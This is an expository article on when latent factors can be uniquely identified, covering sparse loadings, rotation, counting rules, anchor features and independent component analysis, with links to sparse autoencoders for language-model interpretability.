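# Identifiability of sparse factors and the anchoring of learned features to prior concept sets

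## What it means to identify a hidden factor

Latent factor models explain many measured quantities as combinations of hidden ones. Psychologists built the first of these models in the early twentieth century to explain correlations between test scores, and economists and geneticists adopted them later. More recently, researchers have used a closely related model to break a neural network's internal activity into parts that a person can name. In nearly all of these uses, someone eventually interprets an individual hidden factor. Such an interpretation makes sense only if the data determine the factor, and often they do not, because a quite different set of factors would fit every observation equally well. Identifiability theory is the study of when this ambiguity can arise and which extra assumptions prevent it.

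### The model and two readings of it

The common form is

x = Wz + noise

The vector x lists the measurements in one observation. The factors are the hidden variables behind these measurements, and the vector z, called the code, holds their values for that observation. The loading matrix W has one row per measured variable and one column per factor. Each entry of W, called a loading, is the weight of one factor in one measured variable. The researcher sees only x, for many observations, and has to infer both W and z.

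In genetics, x might hold the activity levels of several thousand genes in one tissue sample. A factor is then the activity of a pathway, a group of genes that work together, and the loadings in its column record how strongly each gene follows it. A gene can follow more than one factor. *Bayesian group factor analysis with structured sparsity* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2014) notes that the factors are usually interpreted as overlapping clusters of co-regulated genes.

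In a language model, x is a vector of activations, the numbers that one layer of the network computes at one word of a text. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the word "Canada", whose activation may be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". Each direction is a column of W, and the code records which concepts are present and how strongly. This assumes the linear representation hypothesis, the conjecture that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. In this setting, W is usually called a dictionary and its columns atoms. There may be far more concepts than coordinates in x, in which case the dictionary has more columns than rows and is called overcomplete.

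The usual tool for fitting such a dictionary is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one hidden layer. Its encoder turns an activation x into a code z = σ(E(x − b)), where E is a learned matrix, b is a learned offset and σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. In the popular TopK version, σ keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as Dz + b, with the learned dictionary D in place of W, and training adjusts E, D and b to reduce the squared error of the reconstruction. An SAE feature is one hidden unit together with its atom and its activation on each input. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained SAEs with 4,096 atoms on the 768-dimensional activations of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, and let 40 atoms be active at a time.

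### Two places for the zeros

People call both kinds of model sparse and mean different things by it.

A pathway that involves fifty genes out of ten thousand has a column of W that is almost entirely zeros, which is called loading sparsity. The same pathway may well be active to some degree in every tissue sample, so the code need not contain any zeros. The SAE has code sparsity instead, meaning that the zeros are in the code. Its atom for "country" will in general have nonzero entries in all 768 coordinates, but the code entry for that atom is zero for most words, since most words have nothing to do with countries.

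The uniqueness theorems depend on this distinction. *Matching Criterion for Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis* (Sturma, Kranzlmüller and colleagues, 2025) assumes a known pattern of zeros in W and requires only that the factors in the code be independent. The SAE theorem of Nelson and colleagues limits the number of active entries in each code and requires small sets of atoms to be close to orthogonal, but makes no assumption about zeros within the atoms. A proof of the first kind can therefore apply to an SAE only if the SAE's atoms also happen to be sparse.

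A list of the genes in a pathway specifies where the nonzero entries in a column of W should be, so it fits loading sparsity directly. A list of neurons would be a much less natural way to describe a concept because, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out, single neurons fire on many different concepts.

### A rotation that the data cannot detect

Suppose that the factors are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the noise is normal too and independent across variables. Then x is normal with mean zero, and its covariance matrix contains everything there is to learn about its distribution. That matrix is

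Cov(x) = WWᵀ + Σ

where Σ is diagonal and holds the noise variances. The loadings enter only through the product WWᵀ. Any other loading matrix with the same product gives the same distribution of data.

Such matrices are easy to find. *When it counts* (Frühwirth-Schnatter, Hosszejni and Lopes, 2023) uses a pattern of six variables and two factors, in which the first three variables load on one factor and the last three on the other. If the variables are genes and the factors are pathways, W might look like the left half of the display below, which uses made-up numbers. The right half is W′ = WR, where R rotates the two factor axes by 45 degrees.

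```
              W                    W' = WR
gene 1     2     0              1.41   -1.41
gene 2     1     0              0.71   -0.71
gene 3     1     0              0.71   -0.71
gene 4     0     3              2.12    2.12
gene 5     0     1              0.71    0.71
gene 6     0     1              0.71    0.71

R = (1/√2) ×    1   -1
                1    1
```

Each entry of WWᵀ is the dot product of two rows of W. Three entries are enough to show what the rotation does.

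| Entry | From W | From W′ |
|---|---|---|
| genes 1 and 2 | 2×1 + 0×0 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| genes 1 and 4 | 2×0 + 0×3 = 0 | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| gene 4 with itself | 0×0 + 3×3 = 9 | 4.5 + 4.5 = 9 |

The other entries agree as well, and both matrices yield

```
4  2  2  0  0  0
2  1  1  0  0  0
2  1  1  0  0  0
0  0  0  9  3  3
0  0  0  3  1  1
0  0  0  3  1  1
```

Nothing depends on the angle or on having two factors. An orthogonal matrix satisfies RRᵀ = I, so (WR)(WR)ᵀ = WRRᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ for every such R. This is rotational freedom. The factors that go with W′ are (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₂ − z₁)/√2, and these again have variance 1, are uncorrelated and, because they are normal, are independent. A million more tissue samples would not help. (If the original factors were not normal, their sum and difference would still be uncorrelated but no longer independent, and independent component models exploit exactly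 that trace.)

A biologist would read W as two separate pathways of three genes each, and W′ as one program that raises all six genes plus a switch that raises genes 4 to 6 while lowering genes 1 to 3. Zhao and colleagues note that rotation is irrelevant for prediction or for estimating the covariance, but that anyone who interprets individual factors has to account for it.

W differs from W′ in its zeros. Every gene in W is a pure variable, meaning that it loads on a single factor, and W′ has no pure variables. A researcher with good reason to believe in the zeros can rule out the rotation, and Sturma and colleagues give conditions under which a pattern of zeros leaves only the signs of the columns undetermined. The example also assumes that the data separate WWᵀ from the noise variances. Frühwirth-Schnatter and colleagues show how easily this assumption fails. Without gene 6, the second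 pathway would have only two genes, and their single covariance cannot determine both loadings.

### Order, sign and scale

Some freedom always remains, and most of it is harmless.

The factors have no natural order, so swapping two columns of W along with the matching entries of z changes only the numbering. Statisticians call this label switching. The sign of a factor is also undetermined, since flipping the signs of a column of W and of the factor's values together leaves their product unchanged. *Sparse Bayesian Factor Analysis when the Number of Factors is Unknown* (2018) calls these two a "trivial rotational invariance". The term fits because both are special rotations that leave the pattern of zeros intact, apart from the order of the columns. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) illustrate the sign ambiguity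 with the horizontal position of an object in a picture, which can run from left to right or from right to left, with neither direction more correct.

The remaining ambiguity is scale. Doubling a column of W and halving the corresponding factor gives the same x, just as the same length can be written in metres or feet. Conventions fix the scale. Sturma and colleagues set every factor's variance to 1, and add that even without this convention, the loadings within a column show the relative strength of the effects. Paulo and Belrose (2025) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that SAE training usually forces every atom to have length 1. If an SAE's code entries cannot be negative, the signs are fixed too.

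Identifiability up to signed permutation and scale is all that one could reasonably ask of a theorem. The 45-degree rotation is not a harmless difference of this sort, because it changes which genes belong together. Differences in order, sign and scale are harmless, but they have to be undone before two fits can be compared. Paulo and Belrose observe that shuffling the hidden units of an SAE makes its weights look very different without changing the function it computes.

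### Three questions that run together

The literature on factors asks at least three questions under overlapping names.

Identifiability in the strict sense is a property of a model and doesn't depend on the algorithm or the sample size. In a standard textbook definition, which Nelson and colleagues quote from Casella and Berger, a parameter is identifiable if different values of it always give different distributions of the data. Here, W is identifiable if, given perfect knowledge of the distribution of x, only one W (up to order, sign and scale) could have produced it.

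Run-to-run stability is a property of a fitting procedure. To measure it, researchers train twice on the same data, changing only the random starting point, and check how many features appear in both runs. Paulo and Belrose did this with SAEs of about 131,000 hidden units on Meta's language model Llama 3 8B and found that the two runs shared only 30% of their features.

The remaining question is whether a factor corresponds to a human concept, and answering it requires labels or judgments from outside the data. A factor can be perfectly determined without being one that anyone was looking for. In microscope images of cells, for instance, the laboratory where an image was taken is a real and recurring source of variation. Conversely, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) warns that automatic methods for describing features can produce plausible descriptions even in random settings,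 so a feature that looks interpretable may not reappear in the next run.

Researchers use "identifiability" in different senses. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses it to mean recovery of the true features, "if such features exist", and treats dependence on the random seed as a separate concern. In their paper on SAEs, Nelson and colleagues call a model identifiable when independent trainings on unlimited data would give nearly the same dictionary and codes. The most useful terms come from their more general paper, which distinguishes statistical identifiability, where all best-fitting solutions agree, from structural identifiability, where the solutions agree and are also correct.

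An identifiable model can still yield different features from one training run to the next, because training may fail to reach its unique best solution. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between their runs to an SAE loss with many local optima. SAEs may also agree because they started from the same random seed, even if their features are not identifiable. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at Google DeepMind that every SAE in the public Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed, and they suspect that this explains why another group could match features between SAEs from neighbouring layers so well.

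### What disagreement and agreement between runs can prove

Disagreement between two training runs is more informative than agreement. If the procedure reliably learned a dictionary within a small distance ε of the true one, after matching order, sign and scale, then the dictionaries from two runs would be within 2ε of each other. If they are further apart, the procedure does not reliably find the true dictionary. One run may have found it by luck, but the researcher cannot tell which from the comparison alone.

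This argument concerns the dictionary as a whole. If a network uses more features than the SAE has room for, two runs could learn different subsets, and every feature in both could be genuine. Paulo and Belrose found that features which turned up in only one run often had good descriptions, and concluded that any single run probably misses interpretable features. Their 30% is therefore strong evidence against reading an SAE as the complete list of what a network represents, but weaker evidence against any particular feature. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* also reports that features which are individually unstable together span subspaces that do recur, much as the columns of W and W′ above span the same plane with different axes.

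Repeated fits can agree on an answer that is wrong. Nelson and colleagues illustrate this with ordinary regression, where a straight line is fitted to two variables whose true relation is a curve. If y = x² and x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best line is y = x − 1/6, and every large sample will give that line again. The answer is unique and stable, but it is only the nearest straight line to the curve, and it even predicts negative values of y when x is near 0. The unique answer can be the true one only if the model can express the true structure, which is an assumption about the world that retraining cannot test.

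SAEs can go wrong in a similar way. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial activations from five known features, with two active on average, and made the first feature tend to occur with each of the other four. An SAE that was allowed two active units on average learned all five features correctly. Another, allowed only 1.8, started from the correct solution, but training moved it away, and the units for the other four features each absorbed part of the first. They also prove that with too few active units the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected error, so retraining from other seeds would not help. In a larger version with fifty features, eleven of them active on average, an SAE allowed only five active units had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while the true dictionary had an error of 4.88 under the same restriction. Choosing between the two by reconstruction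 error would therefore have selected the wrong dictionary, and on a real network the true one is not available for comparison.

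## Gaussian factor models with sparse loadings

In a Gaussian factor model, where the factors and noise are normal, recovering the loading matrix W from the covariance matrix WWᵀ + Σ takes two steps. The first is to split the covariance matrix into its shared part WWᵀ and its private part Σ, and the second is to choose among the many matrices W with the same product WWᵀ. Anderson and Rubin separated these steps in 1956, but according to *Sparse Bayesian Factor Analysis when the Number of Factors is Unknown*, econometricians have mostly concentrated on the choice of rotation and taken the split for granted. This is risky with sparse loadings, because the zeros that rule out rotations also remove covariances, and the split depends on having enough nonzero covariances.

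### Splitting shared from private variance

Take a single factor with variance 1 and three variables with loadings λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃. There is nothing to rotate here, so any ambiguity beyond the sign must come from the split. Noise enters only the diagonal of the covariance matrix, and the covariances between different variables are plain products of loadings:

s₁₂ = λ₁λ₂, s₁₃ = λ₁λ₃, s₂₃ = λ₂λ₃

Suppose the three covariances are 0.42, 0.35 and 0.30. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third cancels λ₂ and λ₃:

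λ₁² = s₁₂s₁₃ / s₂₃ = 0.42 × 0.35 / 0.30 = 0.49

So λ₁ is 0.7, up to sign, and division gives 0.6 and 0.5 for the other two loadings. If each variable has a total variance of 1, the noise variances are 0.51, 0.64 and 0.75. The six observed numbers (three variances and three covariances) determine six unknowns, which leaves almost nothing for testing whether a single factor was the right model.

If we drop the third variable, only one covariance, 0.42, remains. Loadings of 0.7 and 0.6 reproduce it, but so do 0.84 and 0.5. The total variances stay at 1 in both cases because the noise variances differ, at 0.51 and 0.64 in the first case and about 0.29 and 0.75 in the second. A factor that loads on just one variable is even harder to identify, since it has the same effect on the data as extra noise in that variable.

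Each factor therefore needs at least three nonzero loadings when the factors are independent. With several factors, this condition isn't sufficient. Suppose one pathway involves genes 1, 2 and 3 and another involves genes 2, 3 and 4. The two pathways have six loadings in total, but genes 1 and 4 share no pathway, so the four genes have only five nonzero covariances, and five equations cannot determine six loadings.

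The counting rule from *When it counts*, by Frühwirth-Schnatter and colleagues, covers such overlaps. *Sparse Bayesian Factor Analysis when the Number of Factors is Unknown* gives the exact rule, which requires that for any q columns of the loading matrix, at least 2q + 1 rows have a nonzero entry in at least one of those columns. This means at least three rows for each column, five for each pair, seven for each triple and so on, hence the name "3579 rule". The two overlapping pathways fail because together they include only four genes. The six-gene example with two separate pathways passes, with three rows for each column and six for the pair.

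The rule is based on an older condition of Anderson and Rubin's, who proved that the split is unique if, after any one row of W is deleted, the remaining rows still contain two disjoint blocks of full rank. Deleting a row removes at most one of the 2q + 1 rows that the rule requires for any set of q columns. By Hall's marriage theorem, the remaining 2q are just enough to give every column two rows of its own, one for each block. Blocks built this way have full rank for almost all values of the nonzero loadings.

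The rule is sufficient but not necessary. Here is a pattern of six genes and three factors that Sturma and colleagues discuss, where × marks a loading that may be nonzero:

```
          factor 1   factor 2   factor 3
gene 1       ×          0          0
gene 2       ×          ×          0
gene 3       0          ×          ×
gene 4       ×          0          ×
gene 5       0          ×          0
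gene 6       0          0          ×
```

Each column has three nonzero entries and each pair of columns has nonzero entries for five genes, but the three columns together cover only six genes, one short of seven. The loadings are still unique up to sign for almost all values.

Comparing the number of unknowns with the number of equations does not settle such cases. Sturma and colleagues cite a 1939 example from Wilson and Worcester with six variables, three factors, and only three zeros in the loading matrix. The model has 21 unknowns and the covariance matrix has 21 distinct entries, yet there are typically two solutions. Additional zeros can help identify a model, as in the six-gene pattern above, but they can also make an identifiable model unidentifiable by leaving some factor with fewer than three nonzero loadings.

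### Triangular loading matrices

Suppose WWᵀ is identified. Removing the rotation among r factors still requires at least r(r − 1)/2 restrictions on the loadings. The most common approach is to require W to be lower triangular with positive diagonal entries. The first variable then loads only on factor 1, the second only on factors 1 and 2, and so on.

To see why this works, let T be the top r rows of W, and suppose that some rotation R produces another matrix of the same form, so that T and TR are both lower triangular. Since T has no zeros on its diagonal, it has a lower triangular inverse, and so R = T⁻¹(TR) is lower triangular too. R is also orthogonal, so its inverse, which is lower triangular, equals its transpose, which is upper triangular. R must therefore be diagonal, with entries of 1 or −1. Because the diagonal of W must stay positive, these entries are all 1, and R is the identity.

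However, the order of the variables now matters. In the six-gene example, gene 2 belongs only to the first pathway, but the constraint requires the second variable to have a positive loading on the second factor. This excludes the true W, even though its zeros are enough to fix the rotation. Moving gene 4 into second place would solve the problem, but a researcher would need to know the pathways beforehand to choose that order.

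The generalised lower triangular form relaxes this. A column's pivot is its topmost nonzero entry. In the ordered version, each column's pivot must be lower than the previous column's, by any number of rows. The unordered version requires only that no two columns have their pivots in the same row. W from the six-gene example qualifies, with pivots at genes 1 and 4. As *Sparse Bayesian Factor Analysis when the Number of Factors is Unknown* reports, the unordered form leaves only the order and signs of the columns undetermined.

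It also helps when the number of factors is unknown. If the model has one column too many, the extra column can have just one nonzero loading, which the researcher can reassign to the noise. If the remaining columns satisfy the 3579 rule, their count is the number of factors.

However, any loading matrix can be rotated into generalised triangular form, so the constraint always fits the data, and the data cannot be used to test whether it is correct. Suppose a seventh gene, placed first in the list, loads with weight 1 on both pathways. Both columns of the true matrix then have their pivot in the first row, which the constraint forbids. The 45-degree rotation from the earlier example turns that row from (1, 1) into (1.41, 0) and satisfies the constraint, but it also gives every other gene two nonzero loadings. The solution is unique, but neither of its columns matches a pathway. If the same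 gene were last in the list, the constraint would return the right W. Sturma and colleagues show that an order in which the true zeros form a staircase can exist only if at least one variable is pure.

### Rotating towards zeros

Psychologists have usually gone about it differently. They fit the model under any convenient constraint and then search through the rotations for the one with the simplest loadings. Kaiser's varimax of 1958 is the classic criterion (it has a second justification that relies on factors that are not normal). Liu, Wallin and colleagues (2022), in *Rotation to Sparse Loadings using L^p Losses and Related Inference Problems*, minimise

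Q(W) = Σ |wⱼₖ|ᵖ, with p greater than 0 and at most 1

where the sum runs over all loadings. The choice of p is what makes this favour zeros, as W and W′ from the six-gene example show:

| Sum over all loadings | W | W′ |
|---|---|---|
| of squares (p = 2) | 17 | 17 |
| of absolute values (p = 1) | 9 | 12.7 |
| of square roots of absolute values (p = 0.5) | 7.1 | 12.0 |

An orthogonal rotation leaves the sum of squares unchanged, so the penalty with p = 2 cannot distinguish the original loadings from the rotated ones. For smaller p, spreading one large loading over two factors raises the penalty. *The Sparse Dynamic Factor Model* (Mosley, Chan and Gibberd, 2023) illustrates this with ten variables, five on each of two factors. As the axes turn through a full circle, the penalty with p = 1 has its minima only where the columns return to their original places or swap, with or without a change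 of sign.

Liu and colleagues allow the rotated factors to be correlated, which widens the search. They prove that if each variable loads on at most one factor, and no factor's column is redundant, the true matrix is the only minimiser for every p up to 1, apart from the order and signs of its columns. Variables that load on several factors weaken this guarantee. In an example with seven variables and two factors, where three variables load on both, p = 0.5 recovers the true loadings while p = 1 gives a matrix with fewer zeros. This happens because the slope of |w|ᵖ is always 1 when p = 1, so a small decrease in the loss elsewhere can offset the increase from turning a zero into a small loading. When p is below 1, the slope becomes infinite at zero, so even a tiny move away from zero raises the loss sharply. This steepness also creates many local minima. Liu and colleagues found that p =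 1 gave similar results to smaller values in most of their simulations and data sets, and they recommend starting with p = 1 and using a value like 0.5 as a check.

All of this assumes that the true loadings are the sparsest ones available. Mosley and colleagues define the true loading matrix as the rotation with the fewest nonzero entries, and they concede that several equally sparse ones may exist. The definition seems reasonable for pathways that involve a few dozen genes out of thousands. It would be much harder to defend for a factor like age, which may affect nearly every gene a little.

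### Checking a known pattern factor by factor

A researcher with a hypothesis about which loadings are zero can ask whether that particular pattern determines the remaining loadings. The matching criterion of Sturma and colleagues is one way to answer this. Its only input is the pattern, drawn as a graph with an arrow from each factor to every variable it may affect, so the researcher can run the check before collecting any data. The factors must be independent.

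The six-gene pattern that failed the counting rule shows the idea. Genes 2 and 4 each load on two factors, but factor 1 is the only one they have in common. Gene 1 loads on nothing else. For these three genes the other factors might as well not exist, and the one-factor formula applies as it stands:

λ₁₁² = s₁₂s₁₄ / s₂₄

Genes 2, 3 and 5 do the same for factor 2, and genes 3, 4 and 6 for factor 3. The Anderson–Rubin condition does not capture this because it applies to the whole matrix at once, and deleting one of the six rows leaves five, too few for two separate blocks of three.

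In other patterns the order of work matters. Sturma and colleagues take one from a well-known data set in Harman's textbook, in which factor 1 affects variables 1, 3, 4 and 5 and factor 2 affects variables 2, 4 and 5. Variables 1, 3 and 4 give the first column. Factor 2 has only its three variables to work with, and two of them, 4 and 5, also share factor 1. By now the contribution of factor 1 to their covariance is available, so one can subtract it:

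λ₂₂² = s₂₄s₂₅ / (s₄₅ − λ₄₁λ₅₁)

The general procedure repeats this step with larger groups. To solve a factor h, the algorithm looks for a variable v and two groups of other variables, A and B, that meet four conditions:

- v loads on h, and otherwise only on factors already solved.
- A and B have the same size, do not overlap and do not contain v.
- The members of A and B can be paired so that the two variables in each pair share an unsolved factor and no factor serves two pairs.
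- Such a pairing becomes impossible once v joins both groups.

With one variable in each group, this is the formula above. For larger groups, determinants replace single covariances. The possible pairing ensures that the determinant of the covariances between A and B is nonzero for almost all loadings, and the impossible one ensures that the larger determinant, with v added to both groups and the contributions of the solved factors subtracted, is zero. The only unknown in this larger determinant is the square of v's loading, so solving for it gives the loading up to sign, and the rest of the column follows. The algorithm then marks h as solved and moves to the next factor.

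If the algorithm solves every factor, the loadings and noise variances are identifiable for almost all parameter values, up to the signs of the columns. The exceptions are special cases, such as when a loading that the pattern allows to be nonzero happens to be zero. If the algorithm stops early, the factors it has solved are still identifiable, and the others may be too. Sturma and colleagues listed every pattern of up to seven variables and three factors that can be put into generalised triangular form, and used computer algebra to find out which are identifiable. The matching criterion missed two out of 174.

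| Patterns | Total | Anderson–Rubin | Matching criterion | With extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 variables and 3 factors, triangular form possible | 562, of which 174 identifiable | 150 | 172 | 172 |
| Up to 9 variables and 4 factors | 64,166 | 16,104 | 20,951 | 21,568 |

The extension in the last column solves for several factors together when they form a dense triangular block with fewer unknowns than covariance entries. Unlike the basic criterion, it can also handle some patterns with no pure variable.

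With n variables, r factors and groups of at most k variables, the worst-case time to check the extended criterion grows like r²nᵏ⁺¹(n + r)³. This was manageable for 25 variables and 10 factors. Sturma and colleagues checked 5,000 random patterns at each of six densities with k = 4, and the criterion succeeded for 10% of the sparsest patterns, many of which had factors with fewer than three variables, and for about 90% of the densest. For 5,000 genes, even groups of one variable give a worst-case bound above 10¹⁸ steps. Without a limit on k, the time may grow exponentially, and Sturma and colleagues conjecture that no method can do much better. The 3579 rule is cruder but can be checked efficiently.

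### Two pure variables or three indicators

The criterion requires knowing the positions of the zero loadings in advance. *Adaptive Estimation in Structured Factor Models with Applications to Overlapping Clustering* (Bing, Bunea and colleagues, 2017) does not require knowing these positions or the number of factors. It allows the factors to be correlated and requires only two pure variables per factor. This seems to contradict the earlier example, in which two variables with a covariance of 0.42 were not enough to determine two loadings.

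Bing and colleagues let each factor have its own variance and require every pure variable to have a loading of exactly 1 or −1. The two pure variables of a factor therefore respond to it equally strongly, and the absolute value of their covariance is the variance of the factor. In the earlier units, where factors have variance 1, a covariance of 0.42 would mean that both loadings are √0.42, or about 0.65 in absolute value. This assumption rules out the solutions (0.7, 0.6) and (0.84, 0.5). So "two per factor" relies on loadings of equal size, and if the true loadings were 0.7 and 0.6, the method would get both wrong.

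Equal size also makes it possible to find the pure variables. Two more conditions are needed here. The absolute loadings of each variable must add up to at most 1, and the variance of each factor must exceed the absolute value of its covariance with any other. Suppose that two factors have variance 1 and covariance 0.3, variables 1 and 2 are pure for one, variables 3 and 4 are pure for the other, and variable 5 loads on each with weight 0.5. The covariances between different variables are

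```
       1      2      3      4      5
1      ·     1.00   0.30   0.30   0.65
2     1.00    ·     0.30   0.30   0.65
3     0.30   0.30    ·     1.00   0.65
4     0.30   0.30   1.00    ·     0.65
5     0.65   0.65   0.65   0.65    ·
```

Bing and colleagues prove that a variable is pure exactly when its largest absolute covariance with another variable is also the largest for every variable with which it shares that covariance. Variable 1 has its largest covariance, 1.00, with variable 2, which has no larger covariance, so variable 1 is pure. Variable 5 has a covariance of 0.65 with every other variable, but each of those has a covariance of 1.00 with another variable, so variable 5 is not pure. A mixed variable always fails this test because its covariance with a pure variable is a weighted mixture of quantities that cannot exceed the factor's variance. Once the pure variables are known,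 linear equations determine the other loadings.

The test can reject a pure variable when loadings are unequal. If three variables load only on one factor, with weights 1, 0.8 and 0.6, the third has its largest covariance, 0.6, with the first. But the first has a covariance of 0.8 with the second, so the test rejects the third. Even equal loadings would not give exact ties in real data, so the LOVE algorithm of Bing and colleagues uses a tolerance. They show that, with enough data and sufficiently distinct factors, LOVE finds the correct number of factors with high probability, misses no pure variable and wrongly includes only variables that are nearly pure. The number of steps grows with the square of the number of variables, which is feasible for thousands of genes. On gene expression data, LOVE tended to group genes with the same functional annotation. This is encouraging evidence for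 the groups, but it hardly tests whether two genes ever follow a pathway with exactly equal strength.

A researcher who knows the pattern does not need loadings of equal size if a third variable is available, and that variable need not be pure. In λ₁² = s₁₂s₁₃ / s₂₃, variables 1 and 2 can be pure while variable 3 loads on any number of independent factors, because the only factor it shares with variables 1 and 2 is the one they both load on.

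When factors are correlated, a variable that loads on one factor can serve as the third variable for another. Sturma and colleagues describe two correlated factors with two pure variables each. Suppose variables 1 and 2 have loadings of 0.7 and 0.6 on the first factor, variables 3 and 4 have loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 on the second, and the factors have a correlation of 0.5. Variable 3 does not load on the first factor, but because the factors are correlated, it has a covariance of 0.28 with variable 1 and 0.24 with variable 2. These covariances are in the ratio 7 to 6, like the two loadings, so 0.42 × 0.28 / 0.24 again gives 0.49. If the correlation is zero, both covariances are zero and the loadings cannot be recovered this way.

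The pure-variable assumption is harder to drop. Bing and colleagues construct an example with three factors and no pure variables in which two loading matrices satisfy all the other conditions and fit the data equally well, but have zeros in different places.

### Anchor features with a nonlinear decoder

Nothing so far allows a gene to respond to a pathway along a curve. Moran, Sridhar and colleagues (2021), in *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding*, replace the loading matrix with a neural network and keep the zeros. In their model, the factors z are normal and may be correlated, and each observed variable is

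xⱼ = fⱼ(mⱼ ∗ z) + noise

Here f is a network with one output per variable, mⱼ is a mask with one entry per factor, and ∗ is entrywise multiplication. A zero in mⱼ means that variable j does not depend on that factor. The masks serve as the loading matrix, but they only determine which factors each variable depends on, and the network determines the form of that dependence.

Pure variables are called anchor features in this literature. Moran and colleagues require each factor to have at least two anchor features that depend on it through the same function. This condition extends the equal loadings of Bing and colleagues. If x₁ and x₂ are both f(z₁) plus independent noise, their covariance is the variance of f(z₁), whatever f is.

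The first part of their main result assumes that the anchors are known. Any two solutions that fit the data equally well then have the same factors, up to reordering and any smooth, invertible change of scale within each factor. This guarantee is weaker than in the linear case, because a factor may be stretched in one part of its range and squeezed in another. Different factors still cannot be mixed, so the 45-degree rotation is excluded.

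If the anchors are unknown, they can be identified from the covariance matrix under two further assumptions. Two anchors of the same factor must have a larger covariance with each other than with any variable that is not an anchor, and each factor's variance must exceed its covariance with every other factor. Moran and colleagues illustrate the second assumption with news articles. If every article about sports also discussed politics, an anchor word for sports would correlate as strongly with a political anchor word as with another sports anchor word, and the two topics could not be told apart from the data. Moran and colleagues stress that the theorem's assumptions concern where the masks are zero, not the prior used to find those zeros.

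In practice they don't search the covariance matrix for anchors, since deciding which entries are close enough would take laborious tuning. They fit the model as a sparse VAE, a variational autoencoder (a network that learns a decoder together with an encoder that estimates the factors) with a sparsity-inducing prior on the masks. Their main test uses 1,000 simulated observations of seven variables. There are two factors with a correlation of 0.6, and apart from noise the variables are

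z₁, 2z₁, 3z₁², 4z₂, 5z₂, 6 sin(z₂), 7z₁z₂

The sparse VAE started with five factors, reduced three to zero and recovered the two true ones. An ordinary VAE found the second factor fairly well but not the first. In repeated simulations with correlations from 0 to 0.8, the sparse VAE matched the true factors better than the ordinary one at every level, although its accuracy declined above 0.4.

This experiment does not meet the conditions of the theorem, so its success cannot confirm it. No two of the seven variables share a function. For example, variables 1 and 2 both depend only on z₁, but one is z₁ and the other is 2z₁. The success suggests that identical functions are more a convenience of the proof than a practical necessity, much as a third variable makes equal loadings unnecessary in the linear case.

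The results on real data are even weaker evidence about uniqueness, because the true factors are unknown. Moran and colleagues report that a model of 300 films produced recognisable groups, such as science fiction and animated children's films, but non-negative matrix factorisation, a simpler linear method, also gave interpretable topics. On gene counts from 3,005 mouse brain cells, the sparse VAE's factors predicted cell type with 95% accuracy, compared with 94% for an ordinary VAE, which has no identifiability guarantee. The theorem also does not guarantee that training will find the unique solution. The objective is not convex, and Moran and colleagues leave the question of when their algorithm succeeds to future work.

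## Independent component models

The linear methods of the previous section use only the covariance matrix. When the factors are not normally distributed, the data contain further information about them. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this information to fix the rotation, without requiring zeros in the loading matrix. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, describe ICA as factor analysis with non-normal factors.

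The standard model is x = Wz, with independent factors z and no noise. Researchers call the factors sources, the observed variables x mixtures, and W the mixing matrix. In the usual example, several people talk in a room with several microphones. Each microphone records a different mixture of the voices, and the task is to recover each voice.

Without noise there is no private variance to separate out, so the covariance matrix gives WWᵀ directly. If W is square and invertible, and C is any matrix with CCᵀ = WWᵀ, then C⁻¹x = Rz for some orthogonal R. Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, points out that principal component analysis (PCA) imposes independence only up to second order, so it makes the components uncorrelated but does not determine R, which independent component analysis (ICA) has to find.

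### Two random signs

Let two factors, z₁ and z₂, each be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The 45-degree rotation from the gene example turns them into u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

| z₁ | z₂ | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

Both u and v have variance 1, and their product is 0 in every row, so they are uncorrelated. A method that uses only covariances cannot distinguish them from the original signs. But u is zero exactly when v is not, so they are dependent.

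Excess kurtosis also reveals the rotation. For a variable y with mean 0 and variance 1 it is E[y⁴] − 3, which is 0 if y is normal. A random sign always has y⁴ = 1, so its excess kurtosis is −2. For u, the fourth power is 4 half the time and 0 otherwise, which gives an average of 2 and an excess kurtosis of −1. At a general angle θ, the excess kurtosis of z₁cos θ + z₂sin θ is

κ₁cos⁴θ + κ₂sin⁴θ

where κ₁ and κ₂ belong to the two factors. With both at −2, the value is lowest on the original axes and rises to −1 halfway between them. A search for the angle with the lowest excess kurtosis would therefore recover the signs. Mixing moves the value towards 0 because sums of independent variables tend to be closer to normal than their parts, as in the central limit theorem.

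If the factors are normal, κ₁ and κ₂ are both 0 and the formula gives 0 at every angle. No other statistic could distinguish the angles either, because the joint density of two standard normal factors is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin, so u and v are independent and standard normal at every angle. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) cites Maxwell's theorem that the normal is the only distribution of independent variables that every rotation leaves unchanged.

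### Comon's theorem

Comon's theorem covers all non-normal distributions, including those with zero excess kurtosis. Suppose the factors are independent, at most one is normal, and W has full column rank. If a matrix B transforms the data x into a vector Bx with as many independent components as there are factors, these components are the original factors, up to order, sign and scale.

Comon's proof uses the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, as Theis (2004) notes in *Uniqueness of real and complex linear independent component analysis revisited*. If two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent of each other, then by this theorem every variable with a nonzero weight in both sums must be normally distributed.

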